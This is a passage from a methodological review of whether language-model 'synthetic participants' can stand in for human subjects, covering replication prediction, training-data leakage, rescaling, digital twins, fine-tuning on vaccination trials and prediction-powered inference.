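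Large replication projects provide much more informative null results. One study in Many Labs 2 had 7,228 participants, compared with 181 in the original. With a sample that large, split evenly between two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for d is only about ±0.05 around the estimate. If people show no effect in such a study and a model shows a moderate one, low statistical power in the human study is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

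### Findings that failed to replicate

If synthetic participants respond like people, they should reproduce the findings that replicate among people and fail to reproduce the rest. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, nine of which had replicated. They generated 1,000 responses per setting, using GPT-4o and three small open-weight models at several temperatures.

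The main score was F1, which combines precision (of the findings the model reproduced, the share that had also replicated in people) with recall (of the findings that had replicated in people, the share the model reproduced). The number of usable studies varied, partly because some outputs were nonsense or refusals. The counts below are calculated from the published scores, and the last column shows the F1 of a rule that declares every study replicable.

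| Model and temperature | Reproduced, of those that replicated | Reproduced, of those that did not | F1 | F1 of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1.0 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The only settings that beat the simple rule left just five usable studies, though Saynova and colleagues consider the results promising. F1 is a harsh measure for this purpose because it doesn't directly count correctly recognised failed findings. Mistral at a temperature of 1.0 correctly flagged three of the four failed findings, but it also wrongly flagged two of the seven sound ones. GPT-4o's results reversed when the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.0, which is a poor sign for a screening tool.

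The scoring also favors uniform answers. When a model gave the same answer for every synthetic participant, the researchers counted the finding as not reproduced. A model that always did this would be scored correct on every finding that failed to replicate, even though it held no information about people. At the two lowest temperatures, the narrow spread of answers also inflated some effect sizes. Twelve exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.

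In the pilot study *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, presented in 2026, Wong and Maier also used Many Labs 2 but added personas with demographic and personality traits. The personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large. The next table shows how often the models gave results consistent with the human replications, with counts inferred from the reported percentages.

| Finding in Many Labs 2 | With personas | Without personas |
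|---|---|---|
| Replicated | 55.6% (5 of 9) | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| Did not replicate | 14.3% (1 of 7) | 0% (0 of 7) |

The models did worse on the findings that had failed among people (1 of 7) than on the others (5 of 9), which fits the many false positives in other collections. With so few studies, though, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). Wong and Maier conclude that consistency is low overall.

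Wong and Maier's result seems to contradict the small models' success at recognising failed findings, but a difference in scoring may explain this. Suppose people show no effect and a model shows a significant effect opposite to the original claim. Saynova and colleagues would count the model as having correctly recognised a failed finding. Wong and Maier's abstract does not define consistency for failed findings, but if consistency requires the same verdict as the human replication, they would count the model's result as a miss.

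Screening is also possible without a language model. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on four replication projects. The models were 70% accurate at predicting whether a finding would replicate, and 71% accurate in a preregistered test on new replications. Useful predictors included the original sample size, the effect size and whether the effect was an interaction. Mistral's best result in the first table, 8 of 11 correct, is about as accurate.

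Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify effects that need replication, and concluded from its tests as a whole that language models can augment experimental methods. A published effect much larger than the predicted one is a natural warning sign, but only if the predictions are on the right scale. Bickley estimates that GPT-4 overstates effects by a factor of about two, and published effects tend to shrink by roughly the same factor when replicated. Unless the predictions are corrected, an inflated published effect would be close to the equally inflated prediction and would not be flagged.

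### Training-data leakage

A model may match a published result because its training text contained the study. The results of Many Labs 2 have been public since 2018, so the models in both tests above could have learned which findings failed to replicate. Such leakage makes a model look more accurate on old experiments than it will be on new ones.

The most common test uses studies that were not public when the model's training text ended. In their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects for unpublished studies, compared with 0.74 for published ones. GPT-4 therefore could not have succeeded on the unpublished studies by remembering their results, unless the results had leaked in some other form, such as a talk, a preprint or a news report. The later *Nature* paper is stricter and also excludes studies that had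 been posted publicly but not published.

Leakage may still have contributed to the 0.74 correlation for published studies, because the published and unpublished groups contain different experiments. If GPT-4's errors were equally large in both groups and unrelated to the true effects, the whole gap would be explained by unpublished effects being about 1.9 times as spread out as published ones. Memory could therefore have improved the predictions for published studies even though their correlation was lower. A cutoff date also does not exclude earlier studies of similar treatments from the training data. Learning from those studies is legitimate if the aim is to predict more studies of the same kind, but it gives little assurance that the model can predict the effects of a treatment unlike any before it.

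Researchers can also show a model the materials of a study and ask who conducted it. A correct answer suggests that the study was in the model's training data, although the model may simply have named a well-known specialist in the topic. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the study was absent, because a model can reproduce a study's result without being able to name the researchers.

Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish the text they train on. Researchers can then search it for a study's title, questions and results. A match proves that the model was exposed to the study, but not that it relied on it. If the search finds nothing, researchers can rule out exact copies, but a textbook or blog post may still describe the result in different words. Training a second model without the relevant documents would measure their influence directly,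 but it would cost much more. The findings from either method apply only to the model examined, not to commercial models trained on undisclosed text.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on recall by changing its input, even when its training text is secret. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used this test on survey predictions for 125 countries. Each prompt contained a country's name and facts about it, such as its GDP and how willing its people were to act on climate change. The researchers swapped the names or reversed the facts. If a model only recalled values for each country, reversing the facts would not change its predictions, but reversing willingness increased the error of all four models. The correlation between predicted and real values fell from 0.51 to 0.06 for Llama and from 0.47 to 0.24 for Claude.

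This rules out pure recall, but not a mixture of recall and inference. Claude's smaller drop could come from recalling more about each country or from giving more weight to other facts in the prompt. An equivalent test for an experiment would keep the recognisable wording, change the treatment so that people should respond differently, and check with new participants whether they do. Schröder and colleagues ran this kind of test with reworded moral scenarios, and the models' ratings changed too little.

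Pairs of original studies and large replications can also help show whether a model has learned published results. Suppose an original study found a d of 0.6 and a much larger replication found 0.2. Most of the extra 0.4 is probably due to luck or selection, so it could not be predicted from general knowledge about people. If a model's effects are closer to the original than to the replication across many such pairs, and its usual exaggeration does not explain the gap, it has probably learned the original results. This check cannot detect a model that has also learned the replications' results, so it works best with replications completed after the training cutoff.

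## Correcting the size: rescaling, richer profiles and training on human data

Researchers with some human results can use them to correct a model's exaggerated effects. The simplest correction shrinks every synthetic effect by the same factor. More involved corrections add information about each person to the prompt or train the model on human answers.

### One factor for every effect

In their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied each of GPT-4's predicted effects by 0.56, which reduced the RMSE from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points. Laypeople's forecasts had an RMSE of 6.0 after rescaling, so GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate.

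The factor that gives the lowest RMSE in a collection of effects is

c = Σ(h_i · s_i) / Σ(s_i²)

It resembles the calibration slope but has no intercept, so a predicted effect of zero stays zero.

Multiplying the synthetic effects by a positive number doesn't change their signs, the ranking of the treatments or the correlation with the human effects. It doesn't change p-values either, because the standard error shrinks along with the effect. A synthetic effect of 6 points with a standard error of 2 becomes 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.1, and both are three standard errors from zero. Cui and colleagues' models produced significant effects for most of the null results in the human experiments, and all of those effects would remain significant after rescaling.

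The next table applies the factor of 0.56 to four invented cases.

| Case | People | Model | Model × 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated effect | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Wrong sign | −2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Interaction that people do not show | 0 | 6 | 3.4 |
| New type of study, where the model understates effects | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |

In the second and third cases, the rescaled figure is closer to the human one, so the RMSE improves. But a researcher relying on it would still recommend a harmful treatment or report a group difference that does not exist. In the last case, as with the Upworthy headlines, rescaling increases the error.

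The right scaling factor can differ between outcomes of the same experiment, as it did in Doudkin and colleagues' persuasion study. It also depends on the model and the task. GPT-6 Astra's direct forecasts of economic experiments already had nearly the right scale, so multiplying them by 0.56 would make most of them too small.

Researchers have to estimate the factor from other studies, because the human result of the new study is what they are trying to predict. Testing the factor on the same studies used to estimate it is too lenient. With a single effect, for example, c = h/s always gives a perfect correction. A fairer test is to leave out one study, estimate the factor from the rest and apply it to the study left out, repeating this for every study. The whole study has to be left out, rather than a single effect, because effects from one study share participants and outcomes.

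### Digital twins

Researchers can try to make each synthetic participant more realistic instead of correcting the results afterwards. They do this by building digital twins, each prompted with detailed information about one real person, such as that person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such twins in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

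The human participants came from a panel whose members had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one of the new studies. The team gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it complete the same questionnaire, with the same question versions that the person had been randomly assigned.

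Peng and colleagues divided the average gap between person and twin by the length of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1 to measure accuracy. They also correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers for each outcome, and repeated both measurements with less informative prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
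| 14 demographic characteristics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that predictions missed by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The extra answers did not improve accuracy significantly over demographics alone (p = 0.37), though they did help the model tell people apart, but only weakly. The 88% that Toubia and colleagues reported for earlier twins from the same panel corresponds to a raw accuracy of 72%, only 9 points above the 63% that random answers achieve.

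Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. The profiles are part of the problem. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to that question, did about as well as the statistical model did with 180 people's answers.

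None of these figures measures treatment effects. An average miss of 1.5 points is three times the half-point effect in the anger example, but the misses would cancel if they were the same in the treatment and control groups. Several of the 19 studies were experiments, which allow a direct comparison:

| Treatment | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to consider accuracy before sharing headlines | No reliable effect | Clear improvement |
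| Writing about gratitude or lack of control | Changed feelings | Changed feelings more |
| Adding a decoy option that makes another look better | Effect | No effect |
| Adding an extreme option that makes another a compromise | No effect | No effect |
| Enrolment in green energy by default | Effect | No effect |
| Organ donation by default | No effect | Strong effect |
| Digital certificate for a luxury product | Raised perceived value | No effect |

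People and twins agree in only two of the seven rows on whether there is an effect, and in one of those the twins exaggerate it. With the accuracy prompt and organ donation, the twins showed the effect that published research predicts, but the people they were modelled on did not. Peng and colleagues suspect training-data leakage. Leakage does not explain why the twins did not show the decoy effect, which is also well known. The team attributes this to the twins choosing too rationally.

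They also asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The human treatment effect fell inside the 95% interval of these predictions in all five experiments, while the twins' effect fell outside it in three. For these five experiments, asking experts would probably have been a better way to predict the human results than running the twins.

### What richer profiles change in treatment effects

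To isolate the benefit of a richer profile, researchers have to run the same experiments with thin and rich profiles. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with simulations of 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The previous section mentioned these interview-based simulations, but a 2026 revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. Each person spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in long questionnaires and took part in five experiments that another team had recently replicated.

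| Profile | Median exaggeration of Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 8.2 times |
| Short self-description | 5.8 times |
| Survey answers | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 5.2 times |
| Survey answers and interview | 4.9 times |

The richest profile removed about half of the excess. A paragraph that participants wrote about themselves removed almost three quarters as much, at a tiny fraction of the cost. There were only five experiments, so each median is the ratio from a single experiment, and small differences between the rows mean little.

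Individual answers improved much more. On questions from the General Social Survey, accuracy rose from 60.4% with demographics to 72.8% with the richest profile, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The richest profile closed about two thirds of the gap to people's own consistency, but the simulated effects were still almost five times too large.

Some of the improvement came from more varied answers. On the survey questions, the standard deviation rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%. The same rise in the experiments would reduce the exaggeration from 8.2 to about 6.6, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from smaller shifts.

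The simulated effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, but with five experiments the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. In one experiment, people showed practically no effect (d = 0.04), but simulations given demographics produced a significant positive effect (0.23) and those given survey answers a significant negative one (−0.16). Adding the interview removed the false positive. Three of the researchers, including Park, are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

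Park and colleagues are more optimistic about individual answers than Peng and colleagues. Their richest simulations were closer to the real person than to a generic respondent, while Peng's twins were closer to the generic respondent. Newer models may be one reason. Another may be that Park's test questions were more closely related to the profiles. Park's team removed from each profile the survey questions it was predicting, but left in other questions from the same survey, which often concern related attitudes. Peng's team tested the twins on entirely new studies, which is closer to how a researcher would use them.

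### Training on other experiments

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples to adjust its parameters. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset built for this purpose from 2.9 million answers by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments.

Their best model started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the conference version of the paper, its predicted answer distributions for studies outside its training data were 36% closer to the human ones than the original model's were. In another version, the figure is 26%, and the trained model outperformed GPT-4o by 13%. When the training data included some conditions of a study and the test used the others, the improvement was 71%.

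These are gains in matching distributions of answers. A treatment effect is the difference between two such distributions, and it can get worse while both distributions get better, as this invented example shows:

| | Control average | Treatment average | Average miss | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 4.3 | – | 0.3 |
| Model before training | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Model after training | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

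Training removes 80% of the average miss and turns a perfect estimate of the effect into one with the wrong sign.

The 71% needs careful interpretation because answers to the same question usually differ little between the conditions of an experiment. A model could therefore match a new condition well just by repeating the distribution it had seen in the others, which would amount to predicting no effect.

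Fine-tuning also helped in Gui and Toubia's grocery experiment, where it reduced the error in purchase probabilities well below what a better prompt had achieved. This error, too, measures how close the model's answers are to human ones, not how well the model predicts the effect of a price change. Training does not necessarily restore the variety of human answers either. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the trained model's answers had a narrow spread.

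### Training a model for one trial

A researcher planning a trial needs to know whether training improves the forecast for their particular intervention. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, from December 2026, tests this on two completed trials that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In both, the outcome was vaccination as shown in official records, not stated intention.

In 2021, the Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments: a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated, an information quiz, a task in which people listed arguments, a prompt about the benefit to others, or no reminders. In 2022, the trial in rural Ghana assigned whole villages to one of four short videos: a placebo, a health message, or an offer of either about $3 or about $10 for getting vaccinated within six weeks. The Ghana analysis included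 3,075 people in 234 villages.

The team set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot and compared the models' predictions with results from another 60%, the held-out sample. (The remaining 20% served to test whether predictions can make the trial's own estimate more precise, which the next section covers.) Each model read a participant's profile, a description of the trial and the assigned treatment, and returned a probability of vaccination. The models came from four training protocols:

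- the released model, without further training;
- training on a corpus of 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys;
- training on the pilot;
- training on the corpus, then on the pilot.

Four open-weight models, two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, were tested under all four protocols in both trials. GPT-4o was tested only as released, giving 4 × 4 × 2 + 2 = 34 combinations of model, protocol and trial.

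In the held-out sample, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models trained on the corpus estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Before this training, the same models had estimated it at between 0.2 and 8.4 points, so training on related studies made the forecasts for the payment worse.

The models learned little from the corpus about who gets vaccinated or why. Their predictions settled near 30%, the average rate in the corpus, even for countries where the actual rate was very different. For three of the four models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The corpus contained only two cash incentives with a measured behaviour. One raised vaccination by one percentage point, and a labelling error made the other appear harmful. It is therefore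 unclear whether a larger and cleaner collection of incentive experiments would have worked.

### No effect and the pilot as baselines

Training on the pilot produced much more plausible effects. To judge whether they were informative, the team compared them with two forecasts that need no language model. One predicts that no treatment has an effect. The other repeats the estimates the researcher already has from the pilot. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points over the five Swedish and three Ghanaian treatments, with ranges across the four open-weight models.

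| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open-weight models, released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Trained on the corpus | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on the corpus, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| Upper limit of sampling noise | 3.5 | 14.3 |

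The last row shows how much error sampling noise in the held-out results can produce on its own. The team repeatedly resampled the held-out participants, or the villages in Ghana, and recalculated the effects. In 97.5% of the draws, the RMSE between the new and original effects was below 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

All the pilot-trained models and both simple forecasts are within these limits, so the data cannot show whether those models learned anything about the effects. The data do rule out the corpus-trained models in Sweden, where their errors are far above the limit.

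The payment alone is slightly more informative. Its effect is significantly different from zero, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 8 points, so the no-effect forecast is wrong here. The pilot-trained models' estimates, from 1.6 to 2.8 points, are well below 4.7 but still inside that interval.

The Ghana benchmark is even less stable. The $10 offer raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the held-out villages, but its effect was about zero when the team added the 20% of the trial it had reserved for the precision test. The $3 offer had a significant effect of 13.3 points in the main analysis, but the effect fell to 9.6 points and was no longer significant when the team dropped one control variable, which allowed it to include more people.

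### Copying the pilot

The pilot-trained models' estimates of 1.6 to 2.8 points are close to the Swedish pilot's own results. In the pilot, vaccination was 1.6 points higher in the payment group than in the control group, or 2.6 points higher after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The models' estimates were closer than the pilot's to the held-out effects in only 30% of comparisons across all five Swedish treatments.

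The Ghana pilot was misleading because it had only ten or eleven villages per group, so chance differences between villages dominated the results. The $10 offer, for example, appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. The prompt contained the village's name, so the models mostly memorised which villages had high rates. Village names explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the predictions. This was no help in new villages, so the models predicted much smaller effects there. For the $3 offer, they predicted 1.8 to 6.6 points, compared with 22.4 in the pilot.

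This shrinkage can make a forecast look skilful. Suppose the true effect is τ and the pilot's standard error is SE. Leaving aside noise in the benchmark, the no-effect forecast has a typical error of |τ| and the pilot's estimate a typical error of SE. If a model multiplies the pilot's estimate by w, the expected squared error is

w²·SE² + (1 − w)²·τ²

With τ = 10 and SE = 12, the two simple forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 12 points. A model that multiplies the pilot's estimate by 0.41 has a lower typical error, 7.7 points, using no information beyond the pilot. The Ghanaian models trained on the corpus and then the pilot had errors of 3.8 to 8.3 points, also below those of both simple forecasts. That improvement is within the range of sampling noise, and shrinking the pilot's estimate could also produce it.

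The same models looked excellent on other measures, but simpler methods did about as well. More than 80% of the vaccination rates from the pilot-trained models were within sampling noise of the held-out rates, but the pilot's own rates were within it as often in Sweden and almost as often in Ghana. In Sweden, models trained only on the pilot reduced the squared error in predicting who would get vaccinated by 15% to 17%, compared with predicting the group's average rate for everyone. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes reduced it by 17%.

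A model can predict individuals well and still miss the treatment effect entirely, because the effect has so little influence on the score. According to the team, an effect of 5 points changes the average squared error of the predictions by only about 0.002.

The team made 72 comparisons between the trained language models and regressions fitted to the same data, covering effects, group rates and individual predictions. The language models were more accurate than the regressions in one comparison, less accurate in 26, and indistinguishable in the other 45.

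### Possible exceptions and limits

GPT-4o estimated the Swedish payment effect at 4.2 points, which matches the published figure for the whole trial. The larger Qwen3 model, trained on the corpus, missed the three Ghanaian effects by only 1.1 points. Both models came out after the trials were published, so these apparent successes may come from having the results in their training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect. Qwen3's small error was probably also partly luck, because the benchmark is so noisy that even a perfect forecaster would usually miss by more. OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish results even though its public training data contain the paper. The smaller OLMo 2 matched the no-effect forecast in Sweden only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every group.

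*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* covers two trials in one area of behaviour, and all its models had been trained to act as assistants, which may make their answers more uniform. Its largest open-weight model has 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current frontier models clearly beat the no-effect forecast in Vivalt's test, but they forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants, and the test included many more effects, which made a real advantage much easier to detect.

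The team expects richer text, such as interviews, to help mainly with predicting who responds. To predict the effect itself, it proposes a training corpus in which each entry describes an intervention, its dose, its setting and the effect researchers measured. The corpus the team used had 87,680 records, each showing one person's outcome under one condition, so no single record contained a treatment effect.

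## Combining synthetic and human responses in one estimate

Rescaling, richer profiles and training all leave the final estimate dependent on the model. Researchers can instead keep some human participants, use their answers to correct the model's errors, and use the model's predictions only to make the human estimate more precise. The result estimates how people respond, and its confidence interval includes the uncertainty about the model's errors.

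### Why accurate predictions can give a wrong effect

Let Y be a person's answer, Ŷ the model's prediction of that answer, and e = Ŷ − Y the error. The treatment effect in the predictions is

E[Ŷ | treatment] − E[Ŷ | control] = τ_H + (E[e | treatment] − E[e | control])

The synthetic effect equals the human effect plus the difference between the average errors in the two groups. An error that is the same for everyone therefore cancels, but even small errors distort the effect if their averages differ between the groups.

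Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, generalize this result by expressing the bias as the coefficient from a regression of the model's errors on the treatment. They also give two conditions a model must meet before a researcher can use its answers in place of human measurements.

The first is **no training leakage**, meaning the model must not have read the studies a researcher uses to check it. Telling a model to ignore what it has read does not help much. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, it completed 344 word for word. When they told it to disregard anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330.

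The second condition is that the substitution **preserves the moment conditions**. A moment condition defines a quantity by requiring some population average to be zero. The mean μ, for example, is the value at which Y − μ averages zero. Replacing human answers with predictions must not change the solution of such equations. In a two-group experiment, the effect stays the same only if the average prediction error is the same in both groups. A model can satisfy this second condition for every possible analysis only if it reproduces every human measurement exactly.

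Checking the second condition requires human answers, and a model's general accuracy is a poor guide to whether it holds. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and related the labels to later stock returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, and even in sign, depending on the model and prompt. They propose collecting human measurements for a random part of the sample and using them to estimate the bias.

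### Prediction-powered inference step by step

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, is a widely used version of this remedy. Suppose 200 people rate a professional's competence, and a model predicts how those 200 people and 1,800 others from the same population would rate it.

1. Average the predictions for the large sample. The result is 5.0.
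2. Measure the error on the human sample. The model predicts an average of 4.9 for the 200 people, whose actual average is 4.1, so its predictions are 0.8 too high.
3. Subtract the error from the large-sample average, which gives 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2.
4. Decide how much weight to give the predictions. A weight λ of 1 keeps the 4.2, a weight of 0 returns the human average of 4.1, and a weight of 0.5 gives 4.15.

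As a formula,

estimate = Ȳ + λ·(P_N − P_n)

where Ȳ is the human average, P_N the average prediction for the N additional people and P_n the average prediction for the n human participants. The model predicts slightly higher ratings for the 1,800 than for the 200, which suggests that the 200 happened to include a few too many harsh raters. PPI adjusts for that bad luck. A constant error in the predictions is in both P_N and P_n, so it cancels.

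If σ and σ_P are the standard deviations of the human answers and the predictions, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and the prediction for that person, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n − 2λρσσ_P/n + λ²σ_P²·(1/n + 1/N)

The variance is smallest when λ = ρ·(σ/σ_P)·N/(n + N), and its value there is

(σ²/n)·(1 − ρ²·N/(n + N))

The first factor is the variance with human answers alone, and the second is the share of that variance that remains when predictions are added. Researchers often convert the reduction into an **effective sample size**, the number of people who would give the same precision without predictions.

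| Correlation ρ | Gain with N = n | Gain with N = 9n | Gain with unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 79% | 96% |

With ρ = 0.5 and nine predictions for every human answer, the estimate is as precise as one from 29% more people, and its confidence interval is 12% narrower. With ρ = 0.3, the estimate is as precise as one from 9% more people, and unlimited predictions would raise that only to 10%.

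The weight matters as much as the number of predictions. If the predictions vary as much as the human answers and ρ is 0.3, the best weight with N = 9n is 0.27. A weight of 1 would make the estimate's variance 51% larger than it would be with no predictions.

### Inflated effects and individual differences

In an experiment, a researcher can apply the same correction to each group and subtract the results. Suppose the human participants show an effect of −0.5 points, while the model predicts −1.2 for the same participants and −1.3 for the additional people. With a weight of 0.3, the combined estimate is −0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.3 + 1.2) = −0.53. The model's 0.7-point exaggeration cancels out because it affects both sets of predictions. If every prediction were twice as far from the average, the best weight would be half as large and the estimate would not change.

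PPI therefore tolerates the most common fault of synthetic participants. But predicting the average effect accurately does not by itself make the estimate more precise. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual answers within each condition, which is high when the model predicts higher answers for the people who do answer higher than others in their group. Shuffling the predictions among the people in each group would leave the model's average effect unchanged, but would reduce ρ to about zero and remove the gain.

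Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show how far apart the two properties can be. They used digital twins that GPT-4.1-mini had produced for the same panel that Peng and colleagues studied, and compared people and twins on 12 classic two-condition experiments. Four of them show the range:

| Experiment | Human d | Twin d | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible reduction in variance |
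|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

The twins reproduced the framing effect fairly well but would not have reduced the number of human participants needed. On proportion dominance (caring more about the share of lives saved than the number), their effect had the wrong sign, yet their predictions were the most useful of all 12. The median correlation was 0.028.

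### Statistical substitutability

Wang and colleagues propose judging twins by **statistical substitutability**, the extent to which their predictions reduce the human data needed for valid inference about a quantity chosen in advance. Suppose a study planned for N₀ people has only n. The twins can replace the missing people if the combined estimate is at least as precise as one from all N₀. Even with unlimited predictions, this requires

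ρ² > 1 − n/N₀

A study that is 10% short needs a correlation above 0.32. To do without half of the people, it needs one above 0.71.

None of the 12 experiments met even the first requirement. For each experiment, the team drew 500 random samples with 90% of the original number of participants, and the twins never made up for the missing people. When the planned sample was only 128 people and 114 took part, the twins appeared to make up for the missing people in 17.8% of the draws for proportion dominance. This was mostly luck, because the small sample had overestimated the correlation in those draws. The variance fell by only 2.9%, while replacing the missing people would have required a reduction of about 11%.

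A person's profile may have little to do with how that person reacts to an anchor or a frame, so Wang and colleagues also tested a survey in which party membership bears directly on the answers. In it, Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other side would rate them. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, with a weight estimated from the complete human data. Weights estimated from smaller human samples often made the result less precise than using no predictions.

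GPT-5.4 also came much closer than GPT-4.1-mini to the average human results in this survey, with a typical deviation of 23 points instead of 45. But its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.19. The closer match to human averages therefore added little of the information that PPI uses.

### Gains in practice

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* tested this approach on real behaviour, using the Swedish vaccination trial from the previous section. It used 1,657 participants as the human sample, treated the outcomes of another 4,972 as unknown, and replaced them with predictions. The models that had failed to forecast the payment's effect still improved precision. Models trained on the pilot improved it by 6% to 15%, depending on the model and treatment, and GPT-4o improved it by 6% to 11% without being trained on the pilot. A 15% gain is equivalent to adding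 about 250 human participants.

These gains were close to what the variance formula predicts. The additional participants made up three quarters of the combined sample, so the formula predicts an effective sample size of 1/(1 − 0.75ρ²) times the human one. The predicted and actual ratios differed by 0.01 on average. GPT-4o's probabilities were often far too high or too low, but this did little harm because they ranked participants in roughly the right order.

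A logistic regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes gained 9% to 15%, within three percentage points of the best language model for every treatment, so a language model was not necessary. The pilot-trained models had already used the outcomes of 1,657 other participants. Adding those people to the human sample would have doubled its size, a far larger gain than 15%.

Most of the gain also depended on using the model's probabilities. When each synthetic participant instead gave a yes-or-no answer drawn from those probabilities, the average gain of the pilot-trained models fell from 10% to 2%. If a model gives one person a 30% chance of getting vaccinated and another a 60% chance, random draws may well return "no" for both, which hides the difference between them. Researchers using PPI are therefore better off recording the predicted probability or average, even though it lacks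 the variety of real answers.

Other applications have had similar results. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating language models as "potentially informative observations" alongside human subjects, who remain the standard of comparison. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula for a mean, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also cite Krsteski and colleagues (2025), who increased the effective sample size by up to 14% in two large social surveys with 100 human responses.

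Gains of this size help little with the conclusions that are hardest to establish. A 13% gain would lower the number of people needed to detect the interaction in the earlier example from 8,000 to about 7,100.

Better models may raise these figures, but the noise ceiling applies here too. If people's answers to a question on two occasions correlate at 0.6, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only √0.6 ≈ 0.77. The limited information in the profile lowers the ceiling further. The conventional statistical model that Peng and colleagues trained on their panel's profiles always stayed below a correlation of 0.29, which would be equivalent to at most 9% more participants.

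Gains can be much larger when the human measurement is a judgment about a text. Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on congressional bills whose topics trained annotators had already classified. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Estimates from the models' labels alone were often biased, with intervals that missed the true value too often. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, their 95% intervals had about the right coverage, and on average they were more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Two careful readers are more likely to agree on a bill's topic than two people with the same profile are to give the same answer to a survey question.

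### Designing a mixed experiment

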